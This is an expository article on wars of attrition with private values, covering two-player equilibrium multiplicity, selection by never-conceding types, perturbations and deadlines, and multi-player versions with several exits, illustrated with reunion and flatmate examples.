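# Wars of attrition with three or more players and private values

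## What a war of attrition is and how private values enter it

A war of attrition is a game in which every player loses something by holding out, but each does so in the hope that someone else will give in first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to describe animals that try to outlast each other over food or territory, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. In most such conflicts, each player knows what winning is worth to him but can only guess what it is worth to the others.

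Three former classmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, would all like a reunion, but one of them has to organise it and nobody wants to. The party will be just as good whoever does the work, so each of them waits a while to see whether another will offer, and in the meantime there is no reunion. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, mentions the search for a reunion organiser as an example of a group choosing a volunteer. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, give the examples of the parents of a crying baby and the members of a university department that needs a chair. The longer one parent stays in bed, the more likely the other is to get up, but the baby keeps both awake until then.

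In the formal game, time runs continuously from zero, and each player chooses a stopping time, the moment at which he will concede (stop holding out) if the war has not already ended. He may also choose never to concede. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define the two-player game by two properties of its payoffs. The return to conceding falls as time passes, so a player who must concede prefers to do it early. At any given moment, a player does better if the other concedes than if he concedes himself. When the first concession ends the war, a player learns nothing along the way except that nobody has conceded yet, so he loses nothing by choosing his stopping time at the outset.

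### Public-good wars and prize wars

The reunion is a public-good war, in which one concession ends the war, everyone enjoys the good, and only the player who conceded bears the cost. Let v be the value of the good to a player, c the cost of providing it, and r his discount rate, which measures his impatience. If somebody else concedes at time t, the player gets v·e^(−rt). If he concedes himself at time t, he gets (v − c)·e^(−rt). If nobody ever concedes, everyone gets zero.

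Suppose that Ana values the reunion at 3, organising it costs her 1, and she discounts at 10% per week. If she offers to organise it at once, she gets 2. If she waits and Ben offers after two weeks, she gets about 2.46, so waiting was better. If Ben takes five weeks, she gets only about 1.82 and would have done better to offer at once.

In a prize war, the players who hold out longest win the prizes. Delay hurts even patient players, because each player still in the war incurs a cost k per unit of time. With two players and one prize, a player who values the prize at v gets v − kt if his rival concedes at time t, and −kt if he himself concedes at time t.

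Maynard Smith (1974) began with this second kind in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. He studied what he called displays, in which the animals do not fight and the one that continues longer wins, rather than contests of strength, such as two stags pushing with locked antlers. Both animals value the prize equally, and a longer contest leaves both worse off. He asked which rule of behavior is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare variant can do better once the population follows it.

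No fixed length of display passes that test. If every animal persists for the same time, a mutant that persists slightly longer wins every contest. Longer displays are also unstable, because once the cost of a contest exceeds half the value of the prize, the animals lose on average and a mutant that gives way immediately does better. The stable strategy is to persist for a random length of time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose average cost equals the value of the prize.

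If persistence times follow an exponential distribution, an animal that is still displaying is always equally likely to give up in the next instant, however long it has already gone on. A player's concession rate is the probability per unit of time that he concedes now, given that he has not yet done so. For a prize worth 5 and a running cost of 1 per minute, Maynard Smith's solution is a constant concession rate of 1/5 per minute. The animal then has about a 2% chance of giving up in the next six seconds and about a 37% chance of still displaying after five minutes. Maynard Smith cited Simpson's 1968 observations of Siamese fighting fish as rough support, since those contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until near the end.

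### Types and what the others believe

In Maynard Smith's model, the prize is worth the same to both animals, so each knows the other's value. They have to randomise, and on average they gain nothing by competing. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this feature unsatisfactory and point out that it disappears once each contestant knows only his own value, for example because only he knows how hungry he is. They credit this step to Bishop and Cannings, who in 1978 found an equilibrium in which each possible value has a definite concession time. Animals no longer need to randomise, and they gain on average. An animal still can't predict when its rival will concede, but now this is because it doesn't know how hungry the rival is.

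To make the same change in the reunion case, suppose the three classmates' values are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 3, and each classmate knows only his or her own. A player's type is his private information, which here is his value. The value distribution gives the probability of each range of types. The chance that Ben's value is at most v is v/3, so Ana puts a probability of one third on its being below 1. Organising costs 1, so if Ben values the reunion at less than 1, he would lose by organising it and will never offer. He is then a never-conceding type, which Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, calls stubborn.

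A strategy is now a plan that gives a stopping time for every type a player might have. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which each type's stopping time is the best available to him, given the others' plans and the distribution of their values. For example, it is not an equilibrium for Ana to offer at once whenever her value is above 1 while Ben and Chloe never offer. If Ben's value is 2, holding out forever gives him 2 with probability two thirds and otherwise nothing, which averages 1.33. But if Ana has not offered at time zero, Ben knows that she never will. By offering an instant later, he would get 1 in the remaining third of cases and raise his average to 1.67.

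Beliefs change in the same way throughout the war. Suppose high types concede first, as they do in a public-good war for reasons given below, and that every type above 2 would have conceded by some week. If Ben is still silent then, his value lies between 0 and 2, and the probability that he will never offer has risen from one third to one half. Ben's current type is the type just about to concede, here 2. If it is falling by 0.1 per week, the chance that Ben offers during the coming week is roughly 0.1/2, so his concession rate is 0.05 per week. A player's concession rate thus depends on both how fast his current type is falling and how wide a range of types remains.

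### The indifference rate

Whether a player in a public-good war with value v above c should wait depends on how fast the others concede. Let x be their combined concession rate. The player compares conceding now with conceding a short time dt later.

- Waiting gains him c if somebody else concedes in the meantime, which happens with probability x·dt. The expected gain is c·x·dt.
- Waiting delays the net benefit v − c, which he could have had now. The loss is r(v − c)·dt.

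The two are equal when

x = r(v − c)/c.

This is his indifference rate, the combined concession rate of the others at which he does not care whether he concedes now or waits a little. Kambe derives it by writing out the full payoff from waiting a given length of time and letting that length shrink to zero. The player waits if the others' combined rate is higher than this and concedes if it is lower.

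With c = 1 and r = 0.1 per week, a classmate with value 3 has an indifference rate of 0.2 per week, and one with value 2 has a rate of 0.1. At value 1 the rate is zero, and a player with a lower value would not offer at any concession rate. If others concede at a constant rate x forever, a player who waits expects a payoff of v·x/(x + r). For v = 3 and x = 0.2 this is 2, the same as he gets by organising the reunion today, which confirms the first rate.

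In the prize war, waiting for a short time dt costs k·dt and wins the prize, worth v, with probability x·dt. The player is therefore indifferent when x equals k/v, the indifference rate. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) uses a running cost of 1 and values of 5 and 10, which give indifference rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Maynard Smith's constant concession rate is also k/v, since each of his two animals gives up at the rate that keeps the other indifferent.

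Levin's general version, which covers both wars, divides the cost of delay per unit of time by the difference between what a player gets if his rival concedes and what he gets if he concedes himself. That difference is v in the prize war but only c in the public-good war, because a player who concedes there still enjoys the good. In the public-good war, the value appears in the cost of delay instead.

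The order of concession differs between the two wars. Suppose Ana's value is either 3 or 2, and she faces the same Ben and Chloe in either case. Waiting another week gives her the same chance of saving the cost of 1 at both values, but she loses twice as much from the delay if her value is 3, because her net benefit is then 2 rather than 1. So whenever waiting is worthwhile at a value of 3, it is also worthwhile at 2, and the higher type never concedes later than the lower one. In a prize war, the cost of staying in for another week would be the same at both values, but Ana would have more to win at the higher one, so players with low values concede first.

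Only the ratio of value to cost matters for these rates. A player with value 3 and cost 1 has the same indifference rate as one with value 6 and cost 2. So it makes little difference whether values or costs are private. In Bliss and Nalebuff's 1984 model, as summarised by Bilodeau and Slivinski, everyone has the same value and costs are private, and in equilibrium the person with the lowest cost volunteers first.

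### One concession among three players

A war of attrition with two players and one prize ends at the first concession. With three players and one prize, it ends at the second, so the players must consider what happens after the first. Klemperer and Bulow (1999) study such wars in *The Generalized War of Attrition*. With three players and two prizes, the war again ends at the first concession, because the other two players then win. Levin illustrates this with penguins that stand at the edge of the water until one jumps in and the rest find out whether there are sharks.

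The three classmates are in the same position as three penguins. Two of them will escape the work, so the reunion can be treated as a contest for two identical prizes, each worth c, with a running cost of r(v − c). The two examples differ in where the private value enters, and therefore in the order in which types give in.

For the prize war, Levin finds that if players' values have the same distribution and all players follow the same strategy, a given type holds out N times as long with N + 1 players and N prizes as with two players and one prize. Suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the running cost is 1. A player with value 0.5 holds out for about 0.19 units of time against one rival, and for about 0.39 against two rivals when there are two prizes. His indifference rate is 2 in both cases. With two rivals, each needs to quit at a rate of only 1, half the rate required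 of a single rival, so each type holds out twice as long.

The same arithmetic applies to the reunion. When all three classmates have a current type of 2, each needs the other two to concede at a combined rate of 0.1 per week, so each concedes at 0.05, for a total rate of 0.15. With only two classmates, each would concede at 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The third classmate does not necessarily delay the reunion, though, because she may be the one who cares about it most.

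So far the players have differed only in their actual values. Now suppose everyone knows that Chloe values the reunion at no more than 1.5, while Ana's and Ben's values can still be as high as 3. At the start, Ana and Ben keep each other indifferent by conceding at about 0.2 per week each. Chloe therefore faces a combined rate of 0.4, well above her own indifference rate of at most 0.05, so she waits whatever her value is. This can't happen between two players, because if one were sure to do nothing for a while, the other would have no reason to wait. Kambe considers this the qualitative difference between the two-player war and larger ones: some players may stand by while others fight. With two players, each one's concession rate must equal the other's indifference rate, but with three, it is not given in advance who concedes or when they start.

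## Solving the two-player war

In a two-player prize war with private values, setting each player's concession rate equal to the other's indifference rate determines when every type gives in, except for one number. Much of the later literature is about how to determine that number.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with one good bedroom. Both want it, neither can move in until the other gives way, and a month of quarrelling costs each of them 1. A value of 0.5 means the room is worth half a month of quarrelling. Each knows their own value but not the other's, and the two values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

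### Two identical players

Suppose first that both follow the same plan, in which type v concedes at time T(v) and higher types hold out longer. Let F(v) be the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) the density, which measures how much probability lies close to v. If the quarrel has lasted until T(v), all types below v have conceded, so Ana, whose value is v, knows that Ben's value is at least v. She can concede now or hold out until type v + dv would concede.

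- Holding out costs her the extra time, T′(v)·dv.
- Ben gives in during that time if his value lies between v and v + dv. Given that it is at least v, the probability of this is f(v)·dv/(1 − F(v)), and she then wins a room worth v to her.

She is indifferent when the cost equals the expected gain:

T′(v) = v·f(v)/(1 − F(v)).

Someone who does not care about the room gives way at once, so T(0) = 0. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(v) is 1 and 1 − F(v) is 1 − v, which makes T′(v) = v/(1 − v). Adding this up from zero gives

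T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v).

Taking a month as 30 days, a flatmate with value 0.2 gives in after about 17 hours, one with value 0.5 after about six days, and one with value 0.9 after six weeks. A flatmate with value 0.99 holds out for 3.6 months, although the room is worth less than one month of quarrelling to them. Holding out that long is not a mistake, because the months already spent can't be recovered. Each day, the flatmate only has to decide whether the chance that Ben yields that day is worth another day's quarrel.

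No type gains by conceding when another type would. If Ana's value is v and she has not conceded by the time type w is about to, waiting a moment longer changes her expected payoff in proportion to v − w. The change is positive while w is below v and negative once w is above it.

Levin checks the formula differently, by comparing the war with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In both, the person with the higher value gets the prize and a person with the lowest possible value gains nothing. A standard theorem then implies that a player with a given value expects to lose as much in the war as she would expect to pay in the auction. For evenly spread values, that amount is v²/2. A flatmate with value 0.5 should therefore expect to lose an eighth of a month to quarrelling, and adding up the cases in which she wins and those in which she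 loses gives the same figure. She wins half the time, so on average she gains 0.25 and loses 0.125, for a net gain of 0.125. In Maynard Smith's version, the expected net gain was zero.

### The free constant

Ana and Ben need not follow the same plan, even though nothing distinguishes them except their names. Let a be Ana's current type and b Ben's. Both rise as the quarrel goes on. Ben concedes at the rate b′/(1 − b), where b′ is the speed at which his current type rises, and this must equal Ana's indifference rate, 1/a. The same holds the other way round:

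b′/(1 − b) = 1/a and a′/(1 − a) = 1/b.

Nalebuff and Riley divide one equation by the other, so that time drops out, and then collect everything about Ben on one side and everything about Ana on the other:

db/(b(1 − b)) = da/(a(1 − a)).

Each side can now be added up separately, and this leaves one constant of integration. In terms of the odds v/(1 − v), the result is

b/(1 − b) = K·a/(1 − a),

where K can be any positive number. If K is 4, Ana's type 0.5 (odds of 1) and Ben's type 0.8 (odds of 4) concede at the same moment. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, write out the concession times. Ana's type v concedes at

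−ln(1 − v) − ln(1 + (K − 1)v)/(K − 1),

and Ben's times follow the same formula with 1/K in place of K. As K approaches 1, both become the symmetric plan.

| K | Ana, value 0.5, holds out for | Ben, value 0.5, holds out for | Chance that Ana gets the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 days | 5.8 days | 50% |
| 4 | 11.6 days | 2 days | 72% |
| 100 | 19.6 days | about 2 hours | 96% |

All of these are equilibria between two people with identical prospects. When K is large, Ben expects Ana to be stubborn, so he gives in early unless he values the room highly. If he is still there after a few days, he probably values it highly, and a small chance that Ana will give in is enough to keep someone with a high value waiting. So Ana needs to concede only slowly, as Ben expected.

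The conditions at the start and end of the war do not help determine K. At time zero, the players cannot both concede with positive probability, since each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other does. With evenly spread values, however, both current types start at 0 for every K. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, explains that the two equations can have many solutions from the same starting point because their denominators are zero there, which makes the rates 1/a and 1/b infinite. As the war goes on, both current types approach 1 for every K, but never reach it in finite time.

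Riley had found a family of this kind in 1980 for exponentially distributed values. If the average value is 1, one player's type v holds out for γv²/2 and the other's for v²/(2γ), where γ is any positive number. Riley conjectured that such a family exists in general, and Nalebuff and Riley proved it for a wide class of distributions. The method is the same, integrating f(x)/(x(1 − F(x))) over the types for each player and requiring the two integrals to differ by a constant.

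The constant's meaning depends on how values are distributed. With evenly spread values, it sets how aggressive the players are relative to each other, and nobody concedes at time zero. If low values are rare, with F(v) = v², the quantity that stays in a fixed ratio between the players is (1 + v)/(1 − v), which equals 1 rather than 0 at v = 0. Suppose Ben's quantity is three times his opponent's. His type 0.5 is then due to concede when the war begins, so he gives in at once if his value is below 0.5, which happens with probability one quarter. The free constant now determines the probability of this instant exit.

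Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also work out the case of values of at least 1 with no upper limit, where the probability that a value exceeds x is 1/x. In one of the many equilibria, Ana gives in at once if her value is below 2, and Ben never gives in if his is 2 or more. Each of these events has a probability of one half.

The lopsided equilibria are hard to dismiss because, as Nalebuff and Riley point out, any player who departs from one of them does strictly worse. Each therefore passes Maynard Smith's test of evolutionary stability, except the limiting case in which one side always yields immediately and the other never yields. There, a mutant on the aggressive side that would give up after a day does just as well as one that would never give up, because its opponent has already yielded.

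Nalebuff and Riley conclude that any visible difference can settle who yields, even one with no bearing on the prize, such as age or plumage. They suggest this may help explain pecking orders. It may also explain why two colour types of a bird would come to specialise in different levels of the same trees, since a contest in which one side nearly always yields is less wasteful for both sides.

As a result, the theory predicts little about who wins. A common response is to study only the symmetric equilibrium, but Myatt objects that most applications involve players who differ at least a little. When players differ, no symmetric equilibrium exists, and there is no obvious reason to choose a nearly symmetric one.

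### What never-conceding types change

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, found a war of attrition with only one equilibrium. Two firms compete in a market, and each has private information about its own costs. The longer the rival stays, the more likely its costs are low. So far, this resembles the flatmates' quarrel. But they also assume that, with some probability, a firm's costs are so low that it earns a profit even while sharing the market, so its best choice is to stay forever whatever the rival does.

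Nalebuff and Riley show how this removes the free constant. They imagine an animal that, with probability p, becomes enraged and fights to the death. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ana is like this, and the same for Ben. When Ana's current type is a, the probability that she has not yet conceded is then 1 − 0.99a rather than 1 − a. The same division as before gives

b/(1 − 0.99b) = K·a/(1 − 0.99a).

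In the original war, the odds became infinite as a and b approached 1, so the end of the war did not rule out any K. Now the odds stay finite. After the last date on which an ordinary Ana would concede, Ben knows that she never will, so an ordinary Ben would not wait any longer. The highest ordinary types of both players must therefore concede at the same moment. Setting a = b = 1 makes both fractions 100, so K must be 1. The last ordinary flatmate concedes after about 3.65 months, and any quarrel that lasts longer goes on forever.

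The equilibrium that remains as p shrinks to zero is the symmetric one, but this result depends on the assumption that the two players are equally likely to be enraged. Suppose instead that the players are otherwise identical, but the probability is four in a million for Ana and one in a million for Ben. The condition that the highest ordinary types concede together then gives a K very close to 4, and making both probabilities a thousand times smaller brings K even closer to 4. So a tiny chance of a never-conceding type does select one equilibrium, but which one depends on the ratio between two probabilities that are too small to measure.

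*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) avoids this difficulty by assumption. It compares conflicts that differ in what the two sides know about each other, so it needs one rule for selecting an equilibrium in all of them. It gives both sides the same small probability of being a "wild type" that never concedes. When the ordinary types are identical, this leaves only one equilibrium, which is symmetric.

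The conclusion is the same if players discount future payoffs instead of bearing running costs. *The War of Attrition with Incomplete Information* (Ponsati and Sakovics, 1995) characterises all the equilibria of such a war without assuming that the players' plans are smooth. In its model, a player who concedes gets a privately known fraction of what he would have got if the other had conceded, and both amounts shrink as time passes. There is again a continuum of equilibria, but only one if some types do best never to concede.

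The reunion fits this form. A classmate with value v who organises it gets v − 1 instead of v, which is a fraction 1 − 1/v of the full value. This fraction is negative when v is below 1, so the public-good war has types who never concede even if no one is enraged.

Suppose only Ana and Ben are involved, with values spread evenly between 0 and 3 and a discount rate of 10% per week. Current types now fall over time. Ben concedes at the rate −b′/b, and Ana's indifference rate is 0.1(a − 1), so the two equations are

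−b′/b = 0.1(a − 1) and −a′/a = 0.1(b − 1).

Dividing and adding up as before gives

b − ln b = a − ln a + C.

Here C is the free constant. Both current types have to fall towards 1 together. If Ana's reached 1 while Ben's was still 1.4, she would never offer after that, and all of Ben's remaining types above 1 would do better to offer at once. Both reach 1 only if C = 0, so the two current types are always equal. Someone with value 2 offers after about 2.9 weeks, and someone with 1.5 after about 6.9 weeks.

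This example also illustrates the two methods of proof that, according to Li, the earlier papers used. Fudenberg and Tirole rank the candidate solutions. In the reunion, a larger C means a higher b at every a, so no two candidates cross and at most one can end at the right point. Ponsati and Sakovics simplify the equations close to the end. When both types are near 1, the relation above becomes approximately

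(b − 1)² = (a − 1)² + 2C.

This is a straight line that reaches the end point when C is zero, and a curve that bends away before the end point for any other C. Li reports that neither argument carries over to three or more players.

Suppose Ana instead faces Chloe, whose value everyone knows to be at most 1.5. When values are evenly spread, a player's concession rate depends on the player's current type but not on the upper limit, so the same equations hold and the two current types must again be equal. Chloe's type cannot be above 1.5, so Ana's must also start at 1.5. Ana therefore offers at time zero whenever her value is above 1.5, which happens half of the time. Otherwise, she and Chloe continue as equals, and a player with a value of 1.25 offers after about five weeks. Chloe cannot stand by against Ana alone, as she did when Ben was also in the game.

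### Uniqueness without irrational types

The types that never concede have good reasons not to in the reunion and in Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly, but usually not in a quarrel over a bedroom or a territory. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object that adding "crazy" types abandons the idea that game theory is about rational players. Other researchers have looked for a unique equilibrium without such types.

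Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, change what the winner pays. In the ordinary war of attrition, fighting stops when the loser gives up, so both players pay for the same length of time. Amann and Leininger also charge the winner for a small fraction β of the extra time she had been prepared to fight. They argue that this is realistic because the winner is still fully engaged when the loser gives up and will spend a little more before stopping. Myatt interprets the same rule as a probability β that Ana doesn't hear that Ben has given in and keeps quarrelling until the date she would have given in herself.

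With any positive β, there is exactly one equilibrium. In the ordinary war, Ana can plan to hold out for ten years at no extra cost if Ben always yields in the first week. Under the new rule, that plan would cost her something even if Ben yielded early, so nobody makes threats that their value doesn't justify. Amann and Leininger show that when values are evenly spread, the equilibrium approaches the symmetric plan, −v − ln(1 − v), as β shrinks to zero.

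This gives the same selection as before. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that the equation pairing Ana's types with Ben's is identical in the two models when β equals the probability of a crazy type. An economist who prefers not to assume irrational players can therefore use the other model and get the same prediction about who wins.

In their abstract, they also claim that both methods work only for distributions with a highest possible value, and that multiplicity persists for others, such as the exponential. But in a note inside the proof, they conclude that a small positive β leaves one equilibrium for every distribution and that the abstract needs correcting. The note is right because, once β is positive, even a player whose value has no upper limit concedes by some finite date, which restores the condition that both sides stop conceding together. The result also agrees with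 Myatt's earlier results, which cover values without an upper limit.

Adding a deadline also leaves essentially one equilibrium. Myatt lets the two players fight only until a fixed time, after which a coin toss decides who gets the prize. Near the deadline, players with high enough values hold on because an even chance of winning is worth the wait. They behave like never-conceding types, but out of ordinary self-interest. One can then move the deadline further and further away.

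### Instant exit by the player who seems weaker

With identical players, all these methods lead to the symmetric equilibrium. Myatt asked what they select when the players differ, and the answer is much less moderate. Suppose that Ana's value can be anything up to 1, as before, but everyone knows that Ben's is at most 0.8. Adding up f(x)/(x(1 − F(x))) for each player and requiring that the highest types concede together gives, for small β, approximately

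a/(1 − a) = β^(1/4) · (b/(0.8 − b))^(5/4).

The factor β^(1/4) shrinks to zero with β. Each of Ben's types is therefore paired with a lower and lower type of Ana's, and in the limit he beats nobody. If Ben's value is 0.4, there is a 40% chance that it is higher than Ana's, but his chance of winning the room is quite different:

| β | Chance that Ben, with value 0.4, gets the room |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
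| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.3% |

When β is one in a million, Ben gives in after about six hours. In the symmetric war between two flatmates whose values go up to 1, someone with value 0.4 would hold out for more than three days.

This happens because a threat to hold out for months is credible only from someone who may value the room very highly. Ana's value can be 0.9 and Ben's cannot, so a long threat from her is always more believable than one from him. As β shrinks, the possible threats become longer and her advantage grows without limit. The comparison doesn't depend on either player's actual value.

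Myatt separates three ways in which one player can seem stronger, and each supports a different conclusion.

- Ana's value is more likely than Ben's to exceed any given level. If all values are well above zero, Ben then concedes at time zero with positive probability, and Ana does not.
- The ratio between those two probabilities keeps rising as the level goes up. Ana then holds out longer than Ben would at the same value, as long as neither has a highest possible value.
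- The ratio rises without limit at very high levels, whatever it does lower down. In the limit of a vanishing perturbation or a distant deadline, Ben always concedes at once.

The last condition depends only on the upper tail of the distribution, so a player can have a lower average value and still be stronger. If both values are normally distributed, the player whose value is more uncertain is stronger, even if her mean is lower. In the published version of this work, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), Myatt states that in a game with a deadline, small differences in perceived strength have large effects, and greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger.

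The smaller the perturbation, the closer the exit is to instant. Myatt gives an example with exponential values, averaging 1 for Ana and two thirds for Ben, in which the perturbation is a deadline that ends the war. If Ben has his median value, there is a 37% chance that he values the prize more than Ana does, but with a deadline at time 10 he wins it only 15% of the time. Even with a deadline at time 10,000, which is 10,000 times Ana's average value, he wins about 3% of the time. Myatt therefore describes the exit as rapid rather than instant for any plausible perturbation.

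The result also requires the players' highest possible values to differ. If Ana's value lies between 0.2 and 1 and Ben's between 0 and 1, then in the selected equilibrium Ben concedes at once when his value is below one sixth. Otherwise they fight, and Ana gives in slightly sooner than Ben would at the same value. Myatt calls equal upper limits a knife-edge case. That is fair if the two limits are chosen at random, but less so if the same outside alternative caps both players' values, as here, where the bedroom is worth no more to Ana or Ben than the rent of a better flat.

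If the result holds, it undermines much of economists' use of the war of attrition to explain delays such as long strikes, postponed fiscal reforms and years of disagreement over an industry's technical standard. Most models of these delays assume identical players and study the symmetric equilibrium. Myatt argues that a slight difference between the sides would end the war almost as soon as it began. Delay would then need another explanation, for example that the weaker side holds out in the hope that new information will make it the stronger side.

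This argument applies less to the public-good war, because the types who never concede need not be rare. A third of people might not care enough to act, for example. The extreme result appears as the share of such types goes to zero, and the share of people who would never organise a reunion is not close to zero. In the war between Ana and Chloe, Ana seemed far more likely to care, yet she offered at once only half the time, and when she didn't, the delay could be long.

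### Features to check with three players

The two-player solution rests on the following features, and a third player puts all of them in doubt.

- Each player's concession rate depends on the other player alone. Ana's current type is enough to calculate Ben's rate.
- After any instant exit, both players are active until ordinary types have stopped conceding.
- Dividing one equation by the other leaves a single relation between two current types. It contains one free constant, and each value of the constant gives an equilibrium.
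- One condition at the end of the war, that the last types to concede do so together, is enough to fix that constant.

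## Deciding what ends the war

A model of a war of attrition with three or more players must specify how many players have to concede before the war ends, and whether a player who has conceded keeps incurring costs while the others fight. Neither question arises with two players, because the first concession ends the war. Agastya and McAfee (2006) point out in *Continuing Wars of Attrition* that for two firms, the game is the same whether costs stop or continue after a firm leaves.

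Suppose Chloe moves in with Ana and Ben, and the flat still has only one good bedroom. Two of the three now have to give way. If Chloe gives way first, she might be able to take a small room and ignore the dispute, or she might have to listen to the other two argue until one of them gives way. If the flat had two good bedrooms, this difference would not matter, because the first concession would end the dispute.

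Levin's lecture notes, which began as Bulow's, use the example of a faculty meeting that cannot end until five people have volunteered for a committee. The chair may let each volunteer go home, keep the volunteers in the room but let them do other work, or insist that everybody pay attention to the end. In Klemperer and Bulow's market examples, a firm that leaves a market too small for all its firms stops losing money. When firms fight over an industry's technical standard, however, all of them lose money until the industry has one, including those that have already given up on their own proposal.

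One model covers all these cases. N + K players compete for N identical prizes, so the war ends at the Kth exit. Each player pays 1 per unit of time while competing and c per unit of time after leaving, until the war ends, where c lies between 0 and 1. Each player's value for a prize is private, and all values come independently from the same distribution F with density f. Let k be the number of exits still to come, which is K at the start and 1 in the last stage. (In this section, K and c no longer stand for the free constant and the cost of providing a good, and k is no longer a running cost.)

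The reunion needs one organiser, so K is 1 and the cost after leaving does not matter. If it needed two, K would be 2, and the first classmate to agree would still have to wait for a second.

### The last exit

When one exit remains, N + 1 players compete for N prizes. The comparison that solved the two-player war applies again, except that a player now wins if any one of her N rivals leaves. She is indifferent when

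T′(v) = N·v·f(v)/(1 − F(v)).

With N = 1, this is the symmetric two-player solution, and with more prizes each type waits N times as long.

### Earlier exits

When two or more players must still leave, one rival's departure is not enough for a player to win. Suppose the three flatmates are competing for one room, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c = 1/2. Nobody has left yet, Ana's value is 0.4, and it is type 0.4's turn to leave. Ana can win the room only if Ben and Chloe both leave within the next few moments. The chance that one of them leaves in a short interval is proportional to its length, while the chance that both do is proportional to its square, so over a short enough interval Ana can ignore her chance of winning.

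She can still influence only how much losing will cost her. In equilibrium, leaving slightly earlier or later must not change that cost. If either lowered it, she would do that instead of leaving when the plan requires.

This condition fixes the speed of the first stage. Suppose that Ana compares leaving now with leaving when type 0.41 is due to go.

- If she leaves now, Ben and Chloe begin the last stage at type 0.4. In that stage, moving from type 0.4 to type 0.41 takes them about 4.8 hours. Ana pays half the full cost during that time, which amounts to 2.4 hours of quarrelling.
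- If she stays, she pays the full cost while the first stage moves from 0.4 to 0.41. When she then leaves, Ben and Chloe begin the last stage at 0.41, which is where they would have been anyway.

The two options cost the same only if the first stage takes 2.4 hours to pass from 0.4 to 0.41, half as long as the last stage takes.

The same comparison works at any stage. A player who leaves when k exits remain makes the others cover the next small range of types at the speed of stage k − 1, and pays c for each unit of that time. A player who stays covers the range at the speed of stage k and pays 1. So the time stage k takes over any range of types is c times the time stage k − 1 takes. Starting from the last stage and working backwards gives

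T′(v) = c^(k−1)·N·v·f(v)/(1 − F(v)).

After each exit, the clock restarts at zero, starting from the type just above the one that left. Levin states that this is the only symmetric equilibrium in which every player's plan remains best after any sequence of exits.

Ana does not gain from larger departures from the plan either. If she stays past her turn while two exits remain, her total cost of losing is unchanged. Once a rival leaves, the last stage starts at a type above hers, where another day of waiting costs more than it is worth to her, so she leaves at once. If she leaves before her turn, her total cost of losing is also unchanged, but she gives up the chance of winning she would have had by staying until her turn.

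The indifference rate, which was enough to solve the two-player war, therefore applies only to the last stage. Ana's indifference rate at a value of 0.4 is 2.5 per month. In the first stage, Ben and Chloe each leave at 5 per month when their current type is 0.4. Their combined rate of 10 per month is four times the rate that would keep Ana indifferent if one exit were enough to win her the room.

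### When leaving brings no relief

If c = 1, the factor c^(k−1) equals 1 at every stage, so the formula no longer depends on the number of exits still to come. Each player picks a stopping time at the start and keeps to it, regardless of who else leaves or when. Klemperer and Bulow call this strategic independence. A flatmate with value 0.5 leaves after about six days whether she has one rival for the room or nine, provided the war is still going on.

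Ana does not change her stopping time when Ben leaves, even though his exit brings the end of the war closer. Suppose she is due to leave soon and everyone still in the war has a higher value than hers. She will lose, and she pays 1 per unit of time until the war ends whether she stays or goes, so she cares only about when it ends. If all players choose their stopping times by the same rule at every stage, the war ends when the player with the Kth-lowest value reaches her stopping time. Ana could shorten the war by leaving early only if the others then left sooner, and in this equilibrium they don't.

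If the number of prizes, N, is held fixed, a player's stopping time does not depend on K, the number of players who must concede. But it is proportional to N. So if a group of a given size needs more people to concede, there are fewer prizes, and each type concedes sooner.

This case is closest to a public good that needs several contributors, since those who have agreed to contribute still want the good and still have to wait for it. Such groups can also deadlock. If each person expects nobody else ever to come forward, nobody has a reason to, because coming forward alone achieves nothing. Kim and Kim, in *Symmetric Equilibria in a Cost-Averting War of Attrition Requiring Minimum Necessary Conceders*, find many symmetric equilibria in a war of this kind and show that only one survives once players allow for one another's occasional mistakes. Klemperer and Bulow's solution avoids complete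 deadlock by requiring sensible play after every exit. If one person did come forward, the others would be in an ordinary war that somebody eventually concedes, so coming forward first is worthwhile.

### When leaving ends the cost

As c approaches zero, so does the length of every stage but the last. Among the three flatmates with c = 1/100, the first leaves after 36 minutes on average. Even a flatmate with a value of 0.99, who would hold out for 3.6 months against a single rival, would leave after about 26 hours if neither of the others had left. In the limit, K − 1 players leave immediately and N + 1 remain to fight over N prizes.

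The players with the lowest values are the ones who leave, even though nobody knows anyone else's value. For any positive c, however small, players with lower values leave before those with higher values, and a smaller c only shortens the time over which they leave. Klemperer and Bulow describe the sorting as perfect.

Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, argues directly that delay is impossible while two or more players still have to leave. Suppose a player who leaves suffers nothing further from the quarrel, and Ana plans to leave in one day if Ben and Chloe are both still there. If each of them has a 1% chance of leaving during that day, she has one chance in 10,000 of winning the room, and she must quarrel for a full day to get it. Waiting half a day would halve the quarrelling but cut her chance of winning to a quarter. So when her planned exit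 is near enough, she does better to leave immediately. The same reasoning then applies to the new exit time, and to the one before that. It stops only when one player still has to leave, because the chance of winning then shrinks no faster than the time spent quarrelling.

At c = 0 exactly, no symmetric equilibrium exists. Under the formula, the first stage takes no time, but the players need some time to find out whose value is lowest. A whole range of types cannot leave at time zero either, because a player in that range would do better to wait a moment in case both rivals left and she got the room almost immediately.

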